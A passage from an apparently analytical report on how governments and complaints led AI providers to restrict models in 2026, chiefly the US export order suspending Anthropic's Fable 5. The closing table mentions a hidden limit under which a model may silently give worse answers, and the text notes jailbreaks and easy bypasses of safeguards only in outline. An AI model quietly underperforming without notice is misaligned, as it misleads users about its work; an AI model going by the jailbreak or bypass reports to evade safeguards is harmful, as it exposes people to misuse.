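The rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, however. Suppose a foreign student in Boston asks Fable 5 to explain a bug. Her request travels to a data centre, the model runs there, and some text comes back. Whether she has received an export depends on what Commerce was trying to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

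- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who handle them and would not reach ordinary users.
- **Dangerous outputs.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify, and a user who reads them has clearly received them.
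- **Access to the running model.** This matches what the department ordered, but export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software.

The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that the models' outputs can justify the order. The department required a licence for the models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Most answers have nothing to do with making such items, and BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

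The government's best argument for controlling access is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce part of a model from enough of its answers, supplying those answers looks a little like handing over the technology.

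The essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, translated from the source code that programmers write and people can read. A skilled person can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be strange to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly because someone might, with great effort, rebuild part of the model from them. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may be easier to automate than reverse engineering, but it is hard to find support for the government's reading in the existing rules.

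In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use. The vote is suggestive at most, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers that an agency already has.

Anthropic might have had another defence, because the regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

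The day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the government's legal framework was at least plausible on its face. But he also doubted that remote use was an export, so the two judgements differ less than they seem to. On these arguments, the department's authority looks strongest over the foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest over ordinary users, who made up nearly all of the people the order affected.

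No judge had settled the question when the controls ended. On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing in part that the law protects Fable 5's outputs as informational material. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which made a quick ruling less likely.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They signed a letter sent to him on June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered part of their question at a House hearing in July. He testified that other agencies had not reviewed the "is informed" letter and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global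 (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. This lets the Commerce Department act quickly, but it also meant that nobody outside the department had to check the case against Fable 5.

### What the June 2 executive order allows

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order on advanced AI that made government review voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials would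 help select.

The executive order neither authorised the June 12 directive nor prevented it. The Commerce Department used a power it already had under another law, and section 5 of the order preserves such powers. A developer could easily have concluded that the decision to release a model was its own, because section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for release.

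Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, when the agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself did not define a covered frontier model. Anthropic had taken part in government testing under earlier arrangements, but when it released Fable 5 there was not yet a procedure under the new order for it to follow.

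The directive probably made it harder for developers to stay out of the voluntary framework. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignores the order's pathway, and that companies now know this. A person quoted by Axios in June had already called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". The Congressional Research Service had warned that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers stay out. The threat of a letter may close those gaps, but without the published standards or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally contain.

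### The government's security case

David Sacks, the White House adviser, made officials' fullest public argument for the export control. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the control as a reluctant last step against a company that he said put its product ahead of safety. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a similar view from inside the administration, reported by the politics website Politico, that the control was "a last resort after begging them for hours".

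The officials had not relied on Amazon alone. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that they had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". If so, the government had some expert support, but the NSA has not published its conclusions. Kessler later testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. His on-the-record testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, but he did not describe any test that CAISI had completed before June 12.

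Export lawyers can reasonably argue that a government should stop a possible export first and debate the technical merits later, a view Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The government can lift a suspension, but nobody can take back an ability that a hostile service has already used. The argument is strongest for a pause of a day or two and weakens with each week in which officials could have tested the technique and explained their findings.

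Another concern, unrelated to Fable 5's safeguards, was possible Chinese access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used the model. That report relies on one unnamed person, but it is consistent with other accounts. According to the White House, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (Axios).

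The dispute grew out of Project Glasswing, for which the government had approved a list of 111 organisations. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Some reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

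If that last report is right, the Amazon jailbreak may have determined when the government took an action that part of it already wanted. The report would also explain why the department chose export controls, which are poorly suited to fixing a jailbreak but are an obvious way to keep foreign users from getting a model. It doesn't explain the restriction on Fable 5 as well, because Anthropic had built that model for the public with strong safeguards.

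### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic argued that the response was out of proportion to the finding. If a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, it wrote, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is largely true if officials apply the standard evenly, because no provider can rule out narrow jailbreaks. An administration official told Axios that officials would not do so, because other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The government's position depends on whether the jailbreak gave people capabilities at that level, which the two sides disputed.

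Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to stop a release under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the June order did not meet this description. Amodei had taken the same view in an essay two days before the order. He called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

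Some legislators also objected to the process, while accepting that the danger might be real. On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration, calling its approach ad hoc and asking for published standards, a chance for companies to answer the evidence, and a right of appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They argued that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models, which would harm the security the restrictions were meant to protect.

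### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Many people suspected another motive because the administration had punished Anthropic only months before. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label, which no American business had received before, barred military contractors from using the models in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

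There is some evidence that the June order was retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks had accused the company the previous October of using fear to win favourable regulation. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

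The documents don't show that the Pentagon dispute caused the order. Hegseth welcomed it in a post, but no account of Friday's calls lists him as a participant. The administration had also worked with Anthropic on Mythos after the contract dispute and approved more than a hundred organisations to use it, which doesn't fit well with a simple wish to harm the company. In June, officials thought Anthropic restricted its models too little, whereas in the contract dispute they had thought it restricted them too much.

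Distrust may explain the government's decision better than revenge. Officials who already thought Anthropic was careless about foreign access and difficult to deal with had less reason to believe it when it called the jailbreak minor. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages". A company on better terms with the White House might have won a few more days to make its case with the same evidence. Nobody can confirm this from the public record, because the government has not released the technical assessment behind its decision or shown how it judged rival models.

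### Powers to compel in Italy and the European Union

Other governments can also force a provider to withdraw a model. Their laws differ in whom they protect and in how much the authority must explain.

| | US order of June 2026 | Italian order of 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Export controls | Data protection | Duties of AI model providers |
| People or places covered | Foreign nationals everywhere | People in Italy | The EU market |
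| Explanation | A private letter with few facts | A public list of suspected breaches | The Commission must state its grounds |
| Hearing beforehand | No formal hearing | No, because the case was urgent | At least 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Duration or status | 18 days | About four weeks | Available since August 2, 2026 |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. It was also concerned about a recent data breach and false statements ChatGPT made about people.

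The Garante temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. This was not an order to switch ChatGPT off, but a chatbot can hardly serve people without processing their data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company was following all privacy laws. Three years later, Anthropic also complied with a government order while publicly disagreeing with it.

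OpenAI could limit the suspension to Italy because the order depended on where people were. A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address, though some users disguise theirs. The American order depended on citizenship and residence status, which an address doesn't reveal. In April, the Garante also published a list of required changes, including clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. OpenAI made enough of the changes to restore the service on April 28. It knew the conditions while it worked to meet them, whereas Anthropic negotiated its conditions in private.

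The European Union has since created a power specifically for AI models. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model beforehand. It can also open a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

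The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned, so it could not have used them in June. A European withdrawal applies to the EU market and doesn't require a provider to stop serving Americans. The Commission also cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The European procedure gives a provider more chance to contest the facts before it has to withdraw a product. That would have suited the Fable 5 case, where the main disagreement was technical. It is less suited to an attack already under way, which the exception for urgency covers. The procedure will protect providers less if the Commission readily calls cases urgent.

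### What Anthropic's compliance shows about its posture

On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic kept both models on sale for several hours after it had the finding and knew that senior officials wanted them withdrawn. It had no binding order until 5:21 p.m., and it withdrew the models within hours of receiving one. Nothing else important changed at that time, so the order explains the suspension much better than the finding or the company's own caution does.

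Almost any company would obey an order backed by criminal penalties, even if it thought the order unlawful, so compliance is weak evidence of what a company thinks of the order. Anthropic's choice to negotiate is only slightly better evidence. A lawsuit might have taken months, and the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to want a quick settlement even if it expected to win in court.

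Anthropic's approach to jailbreaks helped bring about the order. It had released Fable 5 expecting people to find narrow jailbreaks, and it treated this one accordingly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". That is one side's account of what would have happened, and it may understate how much officials already wanted controls. Still, a provider that suspends models at the first serious complaint would probably not have received the order, though it would have chosen to take the model offline itself, at least briefly.

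Anthropic was more willing to restrict a single customer. According to the source close to the company, it cut off the telecommunications firm at the government's request, without a formal order. So in June it was resisting the withdrawal of a whole model over a finding it considered minor, and it had said at launch that it would tolerate such findings. A customer who studied that record on June 11 would have had good reason to expect Fable 5 to stay on sale. To foresee the shutdown, the customer would have needed to know how far officials' trust in Anthropic had fallen.

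## Responding to official requests, investigations and public complaints

Governments can also pressure a provider without ordering it to withdraw anything. An official can ask for a delay, a regulator can open an investigation, and a legislator can publish a letter of complaint. A provider has no legal duty to grant a request or satisfy a complaint. An investigation may oblige the provider to hand over documents, but the provider can usually leave its product unchanged in the meantime.

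A provider's response to an official request, investigation or public complaint is better evidence of its approach to risk than its compliance with an order, but only if it could realistically have refused.

### Why a request can be hard to refuse

An official who makes a request may also have the power to enforce it. After the Fable 5 directive, every American provider knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an afternoon, so an official who asked for a short delay two weeks later didn't need to make any threats.

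Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials ask a provider to limit a release for 13 days, which would cost it $5 million a day, or $65 million. If the provider refuses and launches anyway, officials might order an 18-day suspension. The daily cost would then be higher, at $10 million, because customers would already depend on the model, and the total would be $180 million. Accepting the request is cheaper if the provider thinks the chance of an order is above 36% (65 ÷ 180). If a suspension cost $20 million a day, accepting would be cheaper at any chance above 18%.

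A provider may also cooperate because it wants something from the government, which buys AI services and is writing the rules for future releases. A company that helps officials now may have more say later. It may therefore agree to a restriction it considers unnecessary, even though the request is not an order.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked the company to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government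 had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24. The Axios source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But according to SmarterX, a company blog that summarises other outlets' reporting, Lutnick warned Altman against a public release without government sign-off. If so, Lutnick, who had signed the Fable 5 directive, was telling OpenAI what he expected. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had already shared its plans for a limited release with senior officials before the call, so the call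 alone can't explain why the release was limited.

On June 26, OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies, giving them access to all three versions of the model: Sol (the most powerful), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the cheapest). The companies could use them through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. Quartz (2026) reports that they were also available through Amazon Bedrock. ChatGPT users did not yet have access.

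It is unclear how much control the government had over the list. Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer". In public, OpenAI made the milder claim that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan describe a process in which OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback. Approval and feedback may have had the same effect in practice, since OpenAI would probably not have added a customer that officials had objected to.

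OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and people defending computer systems. The company still accepted the arrangement as the best route to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

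OpenAI also had its own reasons for releasing Sol in phases. It had concluded that the model did not reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself. One reason OpenAI gave for the phased release was that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also wanted to find out how often the new safeguards blocked legitimate work.

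OpenAI might have staggered the release even without outside pressure. According to Axios, the company knew it might need to, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. Outside pressure explains those two conditions better than it explains the staggered release itself.

OpenAI also held back Terra, though it described the model's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. Holding back a model of roughly the same overall ability makes little sense as a response to new dangers, unless Terra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. That is possible, since OpenAI reported strong gains in cybersecurity across all three versions.

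CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On July 7, the company announced a general release for July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began. A source described this to Axios as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*: "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed out that the June 2 executive order made government testing voluntary.

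The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had limited the release because officials asked, and widened it after those officials had finished testing. In Fortune, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described this as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Other critics worry that officials could favour some companies over others. A defender could reply that the restriction was brief and came before anyone had built a product on GPT-5.6, so no customer lost a working service. That is an advantage over suspending a model after launch, but it doesn't answer the complaint about favouritism.

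Some limits remained after the preview. IT Brief UK reports that at general release OpenAI was taking further steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries. It also said that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier safeguards. The geographical limits fit the government's worry about foreign intelligence services, but OpenAI has its own reasons to keep such users out, and neither side has said who proposed the limits.

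### The cryptography findings of December 2026

OpenAI agreed in June to nearly everything officials asked for. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted secrecy but announced no pause in their research.

Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks with the administration had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

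The administration then asked the companies to pause, according to VandeHei, who adds that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* account in which the NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The NSA has since disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The evidence for the request therefore comes from anonymous sources, though more than one outlet has reported it.

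On December 2, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026)). The agency urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the call the same day. The lack of detail led to wild speculation about bank accounts, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

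In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two companies tried to calm people down. The weaknesses, they wrote, did not affect the new post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They announced several restrictions:

- They had limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
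- They were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models, so that the models would not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Only the safeguards on commercial models affect customers directly. The companies didn't say when these safeguards would take effect or which requests they would block. A student who asks how a standard cipher works will probably notice no change, but a professional cryptographer who tests ciphers by attacking them might get many more refusals.

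The companies also defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets this defense as pushing back against proposals to restrict the research.

The finding itself can explain most of what the two companies did. Security researchers normally keep an unrepaired flaw quiet, and both companies would have had good reason to do so even if no official had contacted them. The government probably had more influence over the announcement, because the companies acknowledged consulting it closely on what to disclose and when.

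There is some evidence that Anthropic did not stop all work on the subject. On November 30, weeks after the NSA made its request, according to Faisal, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. However, it may have finished that research before the request, and the companies say the withheld findings are unrelated to the papers. Anthropic could also have paused the sensitive part privately. The companies are withholding the dates that would help settle this.

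A voluntary promise can also make later requests harder to refuse, because officials can present a refusal as a broken commitment. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a self-regulatory accord that technology leaders signed at the White House on September 29. On December 5, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called on the companies to act responsibly "as they committed" in that accord (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

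VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, though he names none. If he is right, GPT-5.6 is only the best-known example of a common practice, and the White House's assurance in July that companies alone make release decisions was misleading.

### xAI's limits on Grok

Consumer complaints are usually easier to follow than security requests because people make them in public. In January 2026, the complaint was that users were undressing real people in photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. They could do this publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1. Over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according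 to Computer Weekly.

xAI at first answered journalists' questions with the words "legacy media lies", as Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) recounts. Its position changed within days:

| Date in January 2026 | Pressure | Company's action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacts X | |
| Later that week | Criticism spreads | xAI limits image generation and editing |
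| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California announces an investigation | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 15 | Ofcom welcomes the measures but continues its investigation | |

The block on editing applied to every user of the Grok account on X, including paying subscribers. X also limited image creation and editing through that account to subscribers, which would make it easier to identify people who broke the rules. A separate measure stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal (DW).

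The restriction was weaker than X's announcement suggested. The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports on January 15 that the block was not yet working, and TechSpot cited reports that it was easy to bypass. X had set no end date, but an open-ended restriction has little effect if people can bypass it immediately.

Pressure is a very good explanation for the change. The company went from dismissing the story to restricting the feature within nine days of Ofcom's first contact, with no new technical discovery in between. It is much harder to say whose pressure mattered. On January 12, Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, warned: "If X cannot control Grok, we will" (The Star's *UK regulator opens probe into X over sexualised AI imagery* (2026)). Malaysia and Indonesia had also blocked the chatbot. California's investigation is a less likely cause, because the state announced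 it on the same day as the new block, unless X knew about it beforehand.

Ofcom also had less legal power than Starmer's warning implied. In an update on February 3, Ofcom (2026) said it could investigate X over its duties as a social network, but that Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover every chatbot in the same way.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Other families sued later. On September 11, 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they assess and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders did not require the companies to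 change their products.

On October 29, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, and adults kept the full service. The company also promised better checks on users' ages. It gave no date for restoring open-ended chat for minors.

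The time between complaint and action depends on which complaint one counts from. Character.AI announced the ban about a year after Garcia's lawsuit, 48 days after the FTC's orders, and one day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The bill's introduction can't have been the main cause, because a company doesn't plan a four-week transition and a replacement product in a day, but Character.AI may have known that the bill was coming.

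In its announcement, Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers, even when content filters worked perfectly. This is unusually direct evidence that outside pressure contributed to the decision. Tighter filters would not have resolved the concern about teenagers, which helps explain why the company removed the whole feature.

But the company had been adding protections for teenagers since late 2024, including a separate model for them and reports for parents. The ban could have been the next step in that programme, or a way to reduce what it might have to pay in court. Any of these motives would have led to the same announcement. China has since turned to rules specifically for companion chatbots, which would make the cause of a restriction there easier to identify.

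### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Until the end of October 2025, people could try it in AI Studio, Google's website for developers to experiment with its models. Senator Marsha Blackburn then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, the model had produced a detailed story about a state trooper and an election campaign, with links that did not support it. Blackburn called this defamation and told Google to shut Gemma down until the company could control it.

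Within about two days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. It explained that it had seen reports of non-developers asking the model factual questions, a use it had not built Gemma for. Developers could still reach the model through Google's API, and anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep using it. Google announced no date for returning Gemma to the site.

This was much less than Blackburn had asked for. Google did not claim to have fixed the false statements, so the removal mainly reduced the number of casual users who would see them. The removal is defensible if the danger is that ordinary people will mistake a developer's tool for a reliable source, but it does little to help someone whom the model defames inside another company's product.

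The letter very likely prompted the removal, given the timing and the subject, even though Google described its reason more generally. Google may already have worried about casual use of the site, but it is very unlikely that it had already planned to act on that worry in the same two days.

### Telling pressure from coincidence

The three consumer cases differ in ways that affect how confident one can be about the cause:

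| | Grok | Character.AI | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Sexualised images of real people | Harm to teenagers from chatbots | A false allegation against a senator |
| Time until action | 9 days after Ofcom's first contact | 48 days after the FTC's orders, about a year after the first lawsuit | About 2 days after the letter |
| What the company restricted | Editing and generating certain images | Open-ended chat | Access through one website |
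| For whom | All users for editing, some countries for generation | Users under 18 | Users of AI Studio |
| Whether it lasted | No end date, but reports of easy bypasses at once | No end date | No end date |
| Evidence that pressure caused it | Strong | Moderate, with several possible causes | Strong |

Timing alone is weaker evidence that a complaint caused a restriction than it looks, because large providers change their products constantly. Suppose a company restricts something at random, once every 14 days on average. The chance of at least one restriction in the nine days after a given complaint is then 1 − e^(−9/14), or about 47%. If only one restriction in 50 concerns the subject of the complaint, the chance of a matching one falls to about 1.3%. The Grok and Gemma cases are therefore convincing because the restrictions closely matched the complaints.

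Even when a restriction closely matches a complaint, the company may have already planned it. The two may also share a cause, such as user reports that reach both the company and a journalist in the same week. Or pressure may affect only the timing, bringing forward a change the company would have made a month later.

The speed of a provider's response is also mixed evidence of what caused it. Google could take Gemma off a website in two days because that is technically simple. Character.AI needed weeks to prepare a different service for teenagers, and a slower response leaves more time for other factors to influence the decision.

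The choice of cases also makes complaints look more effective than they are, because people are more likely to remember a complaint that got a model removed than one that changed nothing. Estimating how often complaints work would require a list of all serious complaints about a provider's products, including those it ignored, and no such list is public.

A company's explanation is most useful as evidence when it is awkward for the company. OpenAI's objection to the GPT-5.6 arrangement is useful because it annoyed the officials whose goodwill OpenAI needed. Google's statement that people were using Gemma incorrectly is less useful because it shifted some of the blame to users.

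### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026 the FTC began another inquiry, this time into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry became public on September 30 and has not yet led to any known product change.

On October 14, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it could pursue a company for overstating how safe its model is, even if the model itself broke no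 rule.

The agency went further on October 26 and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. It also sent demands to individuals at other AI companies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. This is weak evidence that such changes will happen, because a company selling shares has to warn investors about many things that may never occur.

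The available evidence doesn't establish that the FTC inquiry caused the restrictions that came at about the same time. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, two days before the inquiry became public. The company might have known about the inquiry by then, but it attributed the decision to the model's test results, and no document connects the decision to the inquiry. Anthropic's training delay, announced on November 30, came after the subpoenas. That timing is consistent with pressure from the FTC, but also with the company's explanation that it wanted to improve security and alignment.

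The inquiry could also affect the companies in ways that customers don't see. Lawyers might ask engineers to document safety tests more carefully, or marketing staff might make fewer promises. The inquiry could even do harm if it made employees reluctant to write down risks that an investigator might later read about. A settlement would give much clearer evidence about products, because FTC settlements normally list what a company has agreed to change.

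## How a restriction reaches customers and users

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in its own apps, but it had to ask the cloud companies to do the same. Every business that had built on the model then had to remove it or let its product fail.

### From Anthropic to the resellers

Amazon posted its notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, about four hours after Anthropic received the government's letter, according to *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on the outage tracker Pingoru. Amazon wrote that it was revoking access at Anthropic's request and that customers could keep using the other models, including Opus 4.8, "in full confidence".

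Outage trackers could have misled people who relied on them for news of the incident. IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2026) rates it as minor and Pingoru rates it as major, although both copied the same notice. Both list it under Amazon's Northern Virginia region, but Amazon had also been offering Fable 5 from Stockholm. A Swedish company that watched only its local region on one of these trackers might have missed the notice.

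The suspension then reached resellers of Amazon's service. One of them, APIYI, paused Fable 5 at 10:25 p.m., 59 minutes after Amazon's notice (APIYI, 2026). It promised to resume when "the source recovers" but could not give a date. Its customers received an error message from Amazon Bedrock after three failed attempts.

GitHub had offered the model in ten places, including its website, phone app and several code editors, and suspended access in all of them the same day. It added an apology to the top of its launch announcement. Google Cloud's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026), has no such note, though Google may have told customers in some other way. The evidence that the suspension affected Microsoft's office software is thin. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), a summary of a consultant's video, reports that some Microsoft 365 Copilot users also lost the model.

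### What happened to work in progress

The suspension ended running sessions and sent new queries to older models, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic blocks all public access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Someone chatting with Claude could therefore continue with a weaker model. But software that called Fable 5 by name stopped working until somebody changed the code, unless its developer had prepared a fallback. Simon Willison's script, for example, got an error and did not switch to Opus 4.8.

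A fallback model can also answer every request but be too inaccurate for the customer's work. A writer for ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, was using Fable 5 for a software project, and it was working well. The project stopped when Fable 5 was suspended, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the same work.

That is one person's experience, and total losses were probably small. In *Total Recall*, Forrester, a firm that advises businesses on technology, considers substantial damage to companies unlikely because the model was only three days old. Many organisations were testing it, but most had not yet built it into their products. This is an expert judgement and not a survey of losses, but it is plausible, especially since GitHub had left the model off by default for business customers.

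However, the losses were small mainly because the order came so early. Forrester warns that the next suspension might come later in a model's life. It also points out that a company can lose a model it never chose, if a supplier built that model into software the company uses. Such a company might not learn which model it depended on until the software stopped working.

### Visible blocks

Customers at least knew that Fable 5 had gone. Restrictions on individual requests can be harder to notice:

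| Restriction | In Anthropic's apps | Through the programming interface (API) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension on June 12 | Sessions end and new queries go to older models | An error recommending Opus 4.8 |
| Classifier block, under the current rules | A notice, then usually an answer labelled with the older model's name | A stop reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| Hidden limit on AI development, at launch | Possibly a worse answer, with no notice | Possibly a worse answer, with no notice |

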